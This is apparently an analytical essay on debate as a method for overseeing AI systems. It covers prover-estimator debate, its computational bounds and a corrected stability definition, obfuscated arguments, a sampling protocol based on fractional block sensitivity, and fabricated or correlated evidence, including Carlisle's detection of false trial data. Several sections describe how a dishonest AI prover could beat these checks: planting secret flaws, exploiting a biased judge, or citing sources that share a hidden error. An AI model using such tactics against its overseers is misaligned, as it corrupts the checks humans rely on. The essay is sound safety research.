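In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving explained why A-provability is necessary. Debaters could spread any error almost everywhere by rewriting the claim as a polynomial, as in classical interactive proofs. That would provide plenty of evidence for any claim and make every argument stable. But a debater usually would not know the polynomial's values, so it could not use the evidence.

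### How much computation the estimator needs

The other half of the theorem covers dishonest provers. If a prover answers a fraction c of the questions correctly, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average earnings to at most about c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a margin we can choose. A prover that always lies earns at most η. This half requires neither stability nor A-provability, so a prover can't escape the bound by building a delicate argument out of impossible subclaims.

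The estimator is a circuit whose size is at most proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

where n is the length of the question in bits. Each gate in the circuit may run the prover, so the theorem measures the estimator's work relative to the prover's. If the prover is a large model, the estimator may have to run that model once per gate.

η must be well below 1/ρ^(d+1) to leave a clear gap between honest and dishonest provers. The table uses ρ = 2, d = 6 and n = 1,000, which makes the honest prover's guaranteed payoff 1/128. It sets η to a tenth of that payoff and ignores the constant factor in the theorem.

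| | q = 4 | q = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| q · 2^(3q) | 16,384 | about 10.7 billion |
| Bound on the size of the estimator | about 10¹⁵ | about 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Leaves in the whole tree | 4,096 | 1 million |
| Subclaims the prover writes in one debate | 24 | 60 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the two debaters' computation as comparable. This is reasonable in complexity theory because, for fixed q, the bound grows only polynomially in the length of the question and in 1/η. But the bound is enormous for realistic numbers. In both columns, an opponent that could settle individual leaves would do far less work than the bound by settling all of them. With the other settings unchanged, the bound falls below the number of leaves only when the tree is nearly fifty levels deep if q = 10, and never if q = 4.

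But the bound is only an upper limit, and the estimator in the hidden-flaw example needed only a few divisions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether difficult cases require circuits anywhere near as large as the bound allows.

### Probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth

The proof relies on a property called outcome indistinguishability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted from work by Cynthia Dwork and others. Suppose a tester sees a question x, the estimator's probabilities h(x), and a list z of true-or-false answers to the subclaims. Either z contains the real answers, or a program drew it at random from the estimator's probabilities. The tester outputs a number f(x, z, h(x)) between −1 and 1. The probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test f in a certain class,

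|E[f(x, z, h(x))] with real answers − E[f(x, z, h(x))] with drawn answers| < δ

where E is the average over all the questions in training. An estimator that gives each of ten subclaims a 90% chance passes if nobody can guess where the false one is. It fails if, say, the false one usually comes last, because a tester could then look at the last answer.

The prover's choice of subclaim can serve as a test of the estimator. If the prover can reliably pick a subclaim whose probability is too low, the test succeeds, because the real answer to the subclaim it picks is "true" more often than the estimator's probabilities imply. If no such test succeeds, the prover can't gain more than about 2δ per round. The margin η has to cover all the rounds, so δ is about η/(2d). The bound depends on 1/δ², which explains the factor d²/η² in the circuit size.

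To show that a suitable estimator exists, the proof builds one step by step. It starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to all 2^q combinations of answers, and looks for a test that distinguishes its probabilities from the truth by at least δ. If there is one, the proof shifts the probabilities slightly to make the test less successful, then looks for another. This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a guess one mistake at a time. A general theorem about the method implies that the process stops after a number of corrections at most proportional to 2^q/δ².

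The procedure can't be carried out in practice, because finding each correction means comparing the estimator's probabilities with the real answers, which could take exponential computation. But the finished estimator uses only the list of corrections, which can be fairly short even if compiling it is infeasible. Similarly, the factors of RSA-2048 would be easy to use if we had them, but nobody knows a practical way to find them.

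The theorem therefore proves that a good estimator of limited size exists, but doesn't establish how much training is needed to find one. The debates provide some of the information needed for that training, because every profit the prover makes reveals an error in the estimator's probabilities. Whether ordinary training would find good probabilities from these profits is an empirical question.

### A guarantee about averages

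The estimator in the proof runs the prover many times, so the prover's strategy has to be fixed first. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. The theorem shows that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that beats it on average, but not that one estimator beats them all.

Both debaters keep changing during training. An estimator that has adapted to one prover may do badly against the next, so it has to learn quickly enough to keep up. Li and colleagues consider this a significant weakness, because a game is easier and more stable to train on when honesty is the best strategy against every opponent. They later designed a protocol with that property for the same class of problems.

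The result of a single debate is also weak evidence of who was honest. In the example with ten subclaims, a lying prover that says "too low" gains a small reward in nine debates out of ten and takes a large penalty in the tenth. Somebody who looked at one debate and trusted whoever came out ahead would usually trust the liar. Training can still work, because it responds to average rewards over many debates.

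A good average can also hide failures on rare questions. If one question in 100,000 is of a kind that the prover understands and the estimator doesn't, the estimator can be completely wrong about all such questions and still pass every test in the theorem. Such failures might be acceptable for routine research tasks, but not where one wrong answer could do great harm.

Developers can still use averages to check on training. In the table's example, suppose the prover earns 1/128 on average against an estimator as good as the theorem promises. Since dishonest answers contribute at most η, the prover must be answering at least 90% of the questions correctly. If it earns much less, it is either giving wrong answers or unable to find stable arguments for the right ones.

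*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on this distinction between safety and usefulness. It expects the protocol to return no answer to questions without a stable argument, so instability wouldn't make the system give false answers. But it concedes that the protocol would be of little use if it returned no answer to a large fraction of relevant questions.

The guarantee also assumes that the judge is right about the claims at the bottom of the tree. A commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if people always rated positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding claims as improbable. The prover could steer the debate towards claims the judge rated inconsistently. The estimator would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting itself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem, and said it could produce wrong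 answers even if people examined every branch of the tree.

### The error in the first version

The 2025 definition of stability used conditional probabilities instead of marginal ones, which made the main theorem wrong. A conditional probability is the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers the program has already drawn for earlier subclaims. When the prover challenged a subclaim, the estimator had to defend its conditional probability.

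The example with one false subclaim in ten shows why this fails. According to the estimator, exactly one subclaim is false, and each is equally likely to be false, so it assigns the first a 1/10 chance. If the program draws "true" for the first, the second has a 1/9 chance of being false. If it draws "true" again, the third has a 1/8 chance, and so on. If it draws "true" for the first nine, the estimator must assign the tenth a 100% chance of being false.

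The program draws "true" for the first nine subclaims in one debate out of ten. The prover can wait for this to happen and then say that the probability of the tenth is too low. The draws don't affect which subclaim is really false, so the tenth is still true nine times out of ten. The prover gains 0.9 on average from that challenge without knowing anything about where the flaw is.

The estimator could avoid this problem by giving every subclaim a 90% chance regardless of the earlier draws, but then the chance that all ten are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The estimator would have to either give a 35% probability to a main claim it knows is false or contradict itself, and either would help a lying prover.

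Using marginal probabilities solves this problem. The estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false, and it has to defend only the 90% probability it gave each one, whatever the program draws. Its probabilities agree with its verdict on the main claim, and the prover can't exploit them.

The repair makes things harder for honest provers, because a dishonest estimator can now assume any correlation between the subclaims. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving described a stable argument as one where believing each subclaim with 90% probability would justify believing the main claim with, say, 95%. That is plausible if the subclaims fail independently. But an estimator may assign a 10% chance to all of them failing together. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, and so does the main claim. If the argument needs a majority of the subclaims, the estimator can lower the main claim's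 probability even further by assigning a nearly 20% chance to half of them failing.

Errors therefore aren't guaranteed to shrink on the way up the tree, which is why ρ is never below 1 in the corrected version. The factor of 2^(2q) in the size of the estimator's circuit also became 2^(3q), which multiplies the bound by 16 when q = 4 and by 1,024 when q = 10.

### Did this solve the original problem?

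Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading".

Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked her why and suggested two possible reasons. She might already have known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, in which case he thought the result should still significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem. Or she might think that proving a small circuit exists for the estimator gives too little information about what happens in practice.

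Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness, and had never denied that a judge could get soundness by ignoring suspicious arguments. She added that she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post with Christiano.

Her main example of what the protocol excludes is a conjunctive argument, in which every step has to be correct. Many mathematical proofs have this form. Such arguments were unstable under the 2025 definition. The corrected definition allows them in principle but gives them a very poor value of ρ. If all q subclaims must be true, an estimator can reverse the conclusion by lowering its confidence in each one by 1/q, so ρ = q. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is then 1/q^(d+1). With ten subclaims and six levels, that payoff is one ten-millionth and the tree has a million leaves, so the protocol is no better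 than picking leaves at random.

Barnes is right about these arguments. This estimator can't distinguish a long proof with one hidden error from a long correct proof, and it can rate both as equally doubtful. The honest prover can't rely on knowing that every line is correct, because the estimator's error about any one line is too small to help the prover much.

But Pfau also has a point, because the protocol does more than reject every suspicious argument, which would be easy. It gives an honest prover a guaranteed reward for any stable argument and keeps a dishonest prover from gaining much from any argument. Before 2025, no known recursive protocol provably did both for debaters with limited computation. How much this matters depends on how many of the questions we care about have stable arguments, which the theorem doesn't establish.

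Thomas Kwa, another commenter, asked for a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that what matters is how quickly exploring the argument tree reveals which debater is dishonest, not stability alone. Stability trades off against compactness, or how small the argument is, so a short argument doesn't need to be as stable. For example, a proof with 2,048 steps fits into a tree with eleven levels and two subclaims at each branch. Even though every step has to be correct, ρ is only 2 and the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096.

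Pfau suggested testing the question on advice about proofs. The debaters see a proof in a textbook, the judge doesn't, and they debate whether the textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is correct but that the textbook doesn't use. The honest side then has to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau thought this resembled research advice in general, where it is unclear what would count as independent evidence, the usual way to make an argument stable.

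### When the prover knows where the flaw is

In the example with ten subclaims, neither debater knew which one was false. The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows and the estimator doesn't.

Spreading doubt evenly across the ten claims is no longer a defence. If the estimator gives each a 90% chance, a prover who knows that the seventh is false can pick it and say "too high", which gains 0.9. The prover could also pick any of the others and say "too low", for a guaranteed gain of 0.1.

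Irving replied that the protocol assumes both debaters have access to the same heuristics, as copies of the same model or similar models would. He said a result like this requires "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant", where A is the prover and B is the estimator. He thought this condition should hold if the models are similar and the estimator can see the prover's thoughts or context (the text the prover is working from). It won't hold if the prover is a very different or stronger model.

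The theorem meets this condition by letting the estimator's circuit run the prover. Suppose the flaw is in the seventh of ten subclaims, and the prover's program has that location built in. Before giving its real probabilities, the estimator can try provisional ones on a copy of the program. If the copy picks the third subclaim and answers "too low", the estimator learns that the third is probably true, raises its probability, lowers those of the other nine, and tries again. After at most nine trials, only the seventh is left. If the copy picks the seventh first and answers "too high", one trial is enough.

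The program can't hide where the flaw is by giving misleading answers only in trials, because it receives exactly the same messages in a trial as in the real debate. It would have to give the same misleading answers in the real debate, and they would make it lose. The prover can benefit from knowing where the flaw is only by acting on that knowledge, and an estimator with a copy of its program can see how it acts.

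A flaw planted with fresh random numbers is different. Suppose the prover secretly tosses a coin during the debate. As in the earlier example about melting ice, it then multiplies two large primes to get a number N ending in 1. It chooses the primes so that one ends in 7 if the coin lands heads, and neither does if it lands tails. The prover then includes the subclaim that neither prime factor of N ends in 7.

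An estimator given only N can do no better than 50%. A new copy of the prover doesn't help, because it has the same skills but doesn't know how the coin landed or what the primes are. The original prover knows both, so it can always say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and prove it by revealing the primes.

With ρ = 2 and d = 6, the stake just below the main claim is 1/32. An error of 1/2 there earns the prover at least 1/64, twice the 1/128 it gets for a correct answer to the main question when the estimator is honest. The error earns more if the prover places the subclaim deeper in the tree. The prover gets this reward whether its answer to the main question is right or wrong, so training would reward keeping secrets at least as much as telling the truth.

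A planted flaw therefore breaks the protocol if the estimator has no access to the secret. This doesn't contradict the formal theorem, in which the prover's moves depend only on what it has seen in the debate, so it cannot use private randomness.

A relevance rule could exclude subclaims about the factors of an arbitrary number. But if the debate is about a program that the prover wrote, the rule couldn't exclude a subclaim about a branch hidden in that program.

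A better defence is to give the estimator everything the prover used, including its random numbers and working notes. The estimator would then see the two primes and could answer with certainty. If the prover had deleted the primes and kept only a note of which direction to name, the estimator could run a copy from that exact state and see which direction it names. This is feasible when a developer runs both debaters on its own computers, but much harder when the argument depends on something the prover did earlier, outside the debate, such as choosing the random numbers for a model it trained months ago.

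## How delicate can an argument be before its flaws become too costly to find?

Secret primes help the prover in prover-estimator debate because the rules reward it for knowing something the estimator doesn't. Li and colleagues removed those rewards in their 2026 protocol. The prover still breaks its claim into subclaims, but instead of estimating anything, its opponent either shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few subclaims or picks a subclaim at random and continues the debate there.

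Their example is an AI system that does social science research and claims that a statistical assumption in its paper is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept the claim if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the system says that 66 of them qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the system is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of finding one that doesn't qualify, even if the opponent knows nothing about statistics.

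The prover would need fewer false answers if it said that only 50 papers qualify. A single false answer could then support a false conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50 papers to find it. But the conclusion plainly depends on every one of them, and the new rules let the opponent win by pointing this out. A dishonest prover must therefore either give many false answers, which random checks will find, or present an argument that is visibly delicate.

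### Fractional block sensitivity

The protocol measures delicacy by fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how much of its input a program has to read. In *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, Kulkarni and Tal (2013) credit it to earlier work by Tal and to independent work by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013).

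Take the prover's answers to the subclaims and the rule that combines them. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed together, would reverse the conclusion. When 66 of 99 papers qualify, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block. Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to this linear program, which gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B:

maximize Σ w_B, with every w_B ≥ 0, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1

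If the weights had to be 0 or 1, this would count how many sensitive blocks fit without overlapping. Three blocks of 17 fit into 66 papers, with 15 left over. Fractional weights use the leftover papers too and give 66/17, or about 3.9.

A second linear program gives a weight t_i to each subclaim i instead:

minimize Σ t_i, with every t_i ≥ 0, so that the subclaims in any one sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1

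In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get zero, so the weights again add up to 66/17. By a standard theorem, the two programs always have the same optimal value. The opponent can use the block weights to prove that an argument is too delicate, and the subclaim weights to decide how often to check each subclaim.

If ρ stands for this number, three cases show how much it can vary:

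- **A majority vote with two thirds in favour.** Reversing the result takes a sixth of all the answers, out of the two thirds that are in favour, so ρ = (2/3)/(1/6) = 4. With exactly 99 papers it is slightly less.
- **A majority vote with 50 of 99 in favour.** Each of the 50 papers is a sensitive block by itself, so ρ = 50.
- **A conjunction of q subclaims, all answered "true".** Each subclaim is again a sensitive block by itself, so ρ = q.

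If m of the 99 papers are in favour and m is at least 50, then ρ = m/(m − 49). A little spare evidence makes an argument much easier to check, because ρ falls quickly as m rises above 50. It is 50 with 50 papers, 25.5 with 51, about 9 with 55, and just under 2 with all 99.

ρ depends on the prover's answers as well as on the rule. If a debater says that a 99-step proof fails because step 17 is false, ρ is only 1, since the conclusion changes only if that one answer changes. This is why someone who can name the false step can refute a proof with so little work.

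### The sampling protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining subclaims, the number of levels d, and a limit ρ on fractional block sensitivity. The prover answers the main question, and each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into q subclaims and answers all of them. It loses if the rule, applied to these answers, contradicts its answer to the current claim.
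2. The opponent solves the second linear program. If the total weight is above the limit, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i. That subclaim becomes the current claim.

After d rounds, the judge settles the remaining claim, and the prover wins if its answer was correct.

A dishonest opponent can't abuse the second step, because anyone can check the calculation. If the limit is 4 and the prover relies on 50 of 99 papers, the opponent only has to name five papers that would each reverse the majority alone.

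To see why a false main claim is at risk, suppose the prover has answered the current claim wrongly, and let B be the set of subclaims it also answered wrongly. Reversing the answers in B would make every subclaim's answer correct. Correct answers to all the subclaims give the correct conclusion, so this would reverse the prover's conclusion. B is therefore a sensitive block, and its subclaims have a total weight of at least 1. All the subclaims together have a total weight of at most ρ, so the opponent picks one in B with probability at least 1/ρ.

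The prover has then also answered the new claim wrongly, so the same reasoning applies in the next round. After d rounds, the chance that the prover has lost or that the judge is looking at a wrong answer is at least ρ^(−d).

An honest prover never loses if it can find a tree within the limit and answer every subclaim in it, so one lost debate is enough to reject the main claim. A dishonest prover loses none of m debates with probability at most (1 − ρ^(−d))^m. For a question of length n, a number of debates proportional to ρ^d log n makes this probability smaller than 1/n^c for any chosen constant c.

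The table applies this to trees with 99 subclaims at each branch and three levels, which have 99³ = 970,299 leaves.

| What the prover relies on at each branch | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a false claim in one debate | Debates for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99, majority needed | 4 | 1 in 64 | about 300 |
| 50 of 99, majority needed | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| 99 of 99, all needed | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

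In the first case, the opponent needs a few hundred random checks instead of nearly a million. In the last case, random checks take more work than visiting every leaf once.

The deeper the tree, the less delicate an argument can be before its flaws take too many debates to find. If we can run about a million debates on one question, ρ can be as high as 100 with three levels, but only 10 with six, about 3 with twelve and 2 with twenty. An argument that is deep enough takes too many debates to check even if it has a comfortable majority at every branch.

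These figures also assume the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge were wrong about a random 1% of leaves, an honest prover would lose at least one of 300 debates about 95% of the time, so a single loss would not show that a prover was dishonest. Developers would have to compare how often provers lose instead. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a dishonest prover might lose 2.5% of its debates and an honest one 1%. With six levels, the rates could be 1.02% and 1%, and developers would need well over a million debates to tell them apart reliably.

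A dishonest prover could also try to cheat when it breaks up the claim. If it chose its 99 papers from several thousand, all its answers could be true and the conclusion still false. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming a person can easily check whether a breakdown is valid. The protocol rejects breakdowns that are hard to check, even if they are correct.

### Why knowing the location doesn't help the liar

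The prover has to give all its answers before the opponent makes a random choice. If it knows that a certain paper is fraudulent, it can decide whether to rely on that paper, but any set of false answers that reverses the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The proof holds however much the prover can compute and whatever secrets it has. Knowing the two primes lets the prover exploit an estimator's ignorance, but it doesn't help here because the opponent makes no estimate for the prover to correct.

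The random choice protects an opponent who doesn't know where the flaw is. An opponent who does know can go straight to it and win in one debate.

Both protocols can handle the same arguments, though their guarantees differ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the ρ-stability their protocol requires is equivalent to a fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ at the true answers.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sampling protocol |
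|---|---|---|
| When honesty is the best strategy | When the prover commits first and the estimator then finds a best reply (a Stackelberg equilibrium) | Against every opponent (a dominant strategy) |
| What the guarantee covers | The average over many questions | Each question separately |
| The opponent's work | Producing probabilities that the prover can't beat | Solving one linear program per round |
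| Bound on that work for q = 10, ρ = 2, d = 6 and questions of 1,000 bits | A circuit with about 6 × 10²⁰ gates | About 300 debates for a 99% chance, with six linear programs in each |

Each linear program is small with ten subclaims, because there are at most 1,023 possible blocks, but with 99 subclaims there can be up to 2⁹⁹, far too many to list. The solution is obvious for votes and conjunctions, but the opponent might be unable to solve the program for a complicated rule with many subclaims.

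The two protocols give a similarly weak signal in training. In the first row of the earlier table, a dishonest prover may win as many as 63 of every 64 debates, while an honest one wins all of them. Training therefore needs on the order of ρ^d debates before dishonesty becomes a noticeable disadvantage.

### A limit for every protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that the only way to learn the judge's answer to a question is to ask. They combine the honest opponent and the judge into a single checker, which sees the whole tree and can question the prover without limit, but can consult the judgement oracle only m times.

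If a tree's main claim is true, its fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every branch, and each leaf contains a different question, then the sensitivities multiply down the tree. The whole tree therefore has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ^d. The first linear program then gives blocks of leaves weights that add up to at least ρ^d, while the blocks containing any one leaf have a total weight of at most 1.

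If we pick one of these blocks at random, in proportion to the weights, any given leaf is in it with probability at most ρ^(−d). The checker consults at most m leaves, so its chance of consulting one in the block is at most m/ρ^d on average, and therefore at most m/ρ^d for at least one block. If we reverse the judge's answers on that block, the main claim becomes false, but the checker behaves differently only if it consults a changed leaf. Its probability of accepting the claim therefore changes by at most m/ρ^d.

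A checker that is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time in both situations needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. With an error rate of 5%, that is 58 questions for ρ = 4 and three levels. The sampling protocol uses 191 debates to reach the same error rate. For the conjunctions in the table, the minimum is about 873,000 questions.

The leaves must be different questions, because if all 99 steps of a conjunction are the same question, one answer settles them all.

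The bound also includes the work of finding the flaw, which earlier results about the judge's effort left out. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge needs to read at most one more bit than the depth of the circuit, or 21 bits for a conjunction of 970,299 claims. But their result assumes all-powerful debaters, so the honest one already knows which claim is false and only has to point to it.

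### What the dishonest debater saves

Neither theorem relies on P ≠ NP or on one-way functions. The sampling protocol works even if the prover has unlimited computation, and the lower bound holds even if the checker does. In this model, what a dishonest debater saves depends on the shape of its argument, not on the difficulty of the problem hidden inside. With 99 subclaims and three levels, the prover writes 297 answers in each debate whether ρ is 4 or 99, but finding a flaw takes about 64 checks when ρ is 4 and nearly a million when ρ is 99.

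The argument that RSA-2048 is prime is a conjunction, since every interval has to be free of factors. With eight intervals per round and 342 rounds, ρ^d is more than 10³⁰⁸, so random checks are hopeless. A limit of 4 on ρ would stop this version at once, even if the opponent didn't know a factor. But the prover could instead halve the range in each of about 1,024 rounds, which would keep ρ at 2 and stay within the limit. The rules therefore have to limit depth too. With at most 20 levels, a prover that halves the range can't reach a claim that the judge can settle.

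The honest proof that RSA-2048 is composite is also a conjunction, because all 2,047 squarings have to be right. In a tree with eleven levels and two subclaims at each branch, ρ^d is 2,048. The sampling protocol takes no less work than checking every squaring once, but both are feasible. Sampling would help just as little with a proof of 10³⁰ steps, which nobody could check by either method.

Adding support for each step doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each of q steps rests on three pieces of evidence and needs two of them. A vote of two out of three has ρ = 3/2 when all three are in favour, and by the composition rules that Kulkarni and Tal list, values of ρ multiply when one such rule is nested inside another, so the total rises from q to 1.5q. Adding a second complete proof doesn't help either. With two separate proofs of 1,000 steps, only one of which must be valid, the checker still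 needs about 1,000 questions to make sure that at least one has no false step. Barnes's suggestion that honest debaters rely on independent lines of evidence works best in this model when there are many short lines.

The saving is largest for trees that are too big to write out but have plenty of spare evidence at each branch. For smaller trees, Li and colleagues point out that the 2024 transcript protocol needs a person to answer only one question. But it takes time proportional to q^d, which is feasible for a tree with 970,299 leaves but not for one with ten levels and 99 subclaims at each branch, which has about 9 × 10¹⁹ leaves. If ρ is 4 throughout that larger tree, ρ^d is about a million.

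### Getting past the limit

The lower bound assumes that the judge's answers to some questions reveal nothing about the answers to others. This is false for factoring. A number with 896 binary digits has more than 10¹³⁴ candidate factors, but Weis factored one in ten days because factoring algorithms exploit the structure of arithmetic. Human judgement is also partly predictable. Someone who has heard a physicist's view of one iceberg can guess what the physicist will say about the next.

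Li and colleagues doubt that the methods of classical interactive proofs can be adapted to human judgement, because that would require something like reading the code that implements human judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about judgement could help. Chen and colleagues already need only one question when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial.

The opponent could also use what it knows about the subject. The sampling protocol doesn't require any such knowledge, but in practice the opponent may be as capable as the prover. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might let the opponent use this ability to exploit the prover's computational limits. Suppose each conjunction has 99 steps and the opponent can always narrow the flaw down to ten suspicious ones. With three levels, it needs about 1,000 checks instead of 970,299. A prover who knows what looks suspicious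 could hide the flaw elsewhere, but the opponent can guard against this by following its hunches in half of the debates and the weights in the other half. This at most doubles the worst-case number of debates.

The UK AI Security Institute lists a related open problem, which is to bring counterarguments and cross-examination back into debate without letting obfuscated arguments return. In both recent protocols, the opponent can only assign probabilities or choose where to look, and can't argue that a subclaim is wrong.

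Delicate arguments are less of a problem when a computer can check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to write their mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify, and using debate only for claims that need human judgement. A computer can then easily check every step in a conjunction of a million formal steps. This would help with mathematics and some claims about software, but not with a long argument that depends on every one of its expert judgements being right.

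## Is fabricating evidence cheaper than detecting the fabrication?

A computer that can check every line of a formal proof still can't verify that a patient existed. Suppose a debater claims that a new anaesthetic lets people wake up sooner, and supports this with a trial of 100 patients. One of the basic claims in its argument is that patient 41 woke after 12 minutes. If the patient really took 31 minutes, nobody can discover this by reasoning about the rest of the argument, because both times are plausible.

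In the factoring debate, N determines the factors, so an opponent with enough computation could always find the false interval. The anaesthetic argument doesn't contain the information needed to check when patient 41 woke up. That information is in a hospital record or a nurse's memory, and even an opponent with unlimited computation would have to obtain it from there. For empirical claims, location cost therefore includes measurements, which faster computers do little to speed up.

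### Invented data, selected data and shared errors

A debater can fabricate data by making up patients or by changing the records of real ones. Either way, at least one record is false, and someone who looked up that patient would notice.

A debater can mislead by reporting results selectively, without falsifying any records. Suppose the anaesthetic does nothing, and a researcher compares the two groups of patients on 20 unrelated outcomes. Each comparison has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A debater who reports only a significant outcome has told the truth about every patient. To refute the argument, the opponent needs to know about the other 19 comparisons.

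Several sources can also share one hidden error. Eleven studies that used the same badly calibrated monitor may agree with one another and all be wrong. This resembles an obfuscated argument, because the debater who cites the studies may not know about the error either.

### Buying stability with a majority vote

Shared errors matter for prover-estimator debate, where an honest prover needs a stable argument, and an argument is not stable if every step has to be right. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed making such an argument stable by replacing each piece of evidence with a majority vote among several independent pieces. They based this on John von Neumann's 1956 method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

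Suppose an argument has 100 steps and the evidence for each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that the evidence is right for all 100 steps is about 37%. If each step is instead decided by a majority vote of eleven independent pieces of evidence, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of the 100 votes gives the wrong result is about 1 in 23 million.

The formal condition is called s-supportedness. For every question the judge would have to answer, there must be s other questions whose answers each match the true answer with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), where n is the length of the original question and ε is a small tolerance. The definition expresses independence by requiring this bound to hold whatever the answers to the other questions are.

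The theorem also requires a lot of evidence. The construction takes a vote at every level of the tree, and every copy of a subclaim needs fresh evidence, so with κ votes at each of d levels, each original question needs κ^d independent pieces of evidence. Five votes at each of six levels would require 15,625 pieces, far more than most empirical questions have.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that nobody can verify s-supportedness by questioning the judge. The judge would say that all eleven studies support a step whether the studies were independent and right or shared a mistake. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the researchers produced the studies, for example which monitors they used.

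This affects safety as well as usefulness. Without the construction, an honest prover with an unstable argument merely goes unrewarded. The construction changes the claim under debate to one that most of the evidence supports each step. If the pieces of evidence share an error, this new claim can be true when the original is false, and an honest debate will then endorse the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that debaters could argue about whether the evidence is independent, but left open how to do this in general.

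Under the July 2026 correction, ρ is never below 1, which rules out the theorem in its original form because it guaranteed arguments with ρ = 1/2. Even a unanimous vote among many pieces of evidence has a ρ of nearly 2, so adding votes to an argument with q necessary steps raises its ρ from q to almost 2q.

The corrected paper instead gives the example of a drug that works in two thirds of the published studies, so the conclusion that it works has more evidence than it needs. That conclusion is stable without any assumption about independence. But if the judge accepts each study and most of them share the same mistake, the verdict will still be wrong.

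### What correlated evidence is worth

Partial correlation is more common than a single error that spoils everything. Take s measurements whose errors each have variance v, and suppose the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is

(v/s) · (1 + (s − 1)r)

because each of the s errors is correlated with s − 1 others. If the errors were independent, the variance would be v/s. The s measurements are therefore worth only

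s / (1 + (s − 1)r)

independent ones. Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, a term from Leslie Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965). They need it because people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers.

| Correlation r | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items | 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
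| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The value never exceeds 1/r. With a correlation of only 0.01, a million items are worth no more than 100 independent ones.

These figures are for averages, and a majority vote can do much worse. If 100 items are independent and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than 1 in 10⁷⁰. Now suppose that in one case out of 10,000, a shared mistake makes every item wrong. In all other cases the items fail independently, at a rate that keeps each item's overall chance of being wrong at 1%. The correlation between any two items' errors is about 0.01, but the majority is wrong in at least one case out of 10,000, however many items there are.

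Checking items one at a time can't reveal that their errors tend to occur together, since each item still has a 1% error rate. An auditor would have to test the same sources on thousands of questions with known answers, and might still miss the one case where they all failed. A dishonest debater could also look for sources that share an assumption, which would be easy if copies of one model produced all the evidence.

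### Trials submitted to a medical journal

The best measurements of how often people detect invented data come from medicine. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, developed a test for randomised trials. These trials assign patients to treatments by chance, so differences in age or weight between the groups at the start should follow a known distribution. According to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, Carlisle reported in 2012 that one researcher's trials were far from that distribution. An investigation led to the retraction of 172 papers.

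Carlisle then examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020 (*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, 2020). He had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements for 153 of them, and only the manuscript with its summary figures for the rest.

| | With patient data | Without patient data |
|---|---|---|
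| Trials examined | 153 | 373 |
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged fatally flawed | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

Summary figures are easy to fake because there are so few of them. A paper typically reports averages and spreads for about five variables, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle checked the spreadsheets for repeated sequences, duplicated rows, impossible values and odd patterns in the last digits. At its usual threshold for suspicion, his older test on the summary figures would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data.

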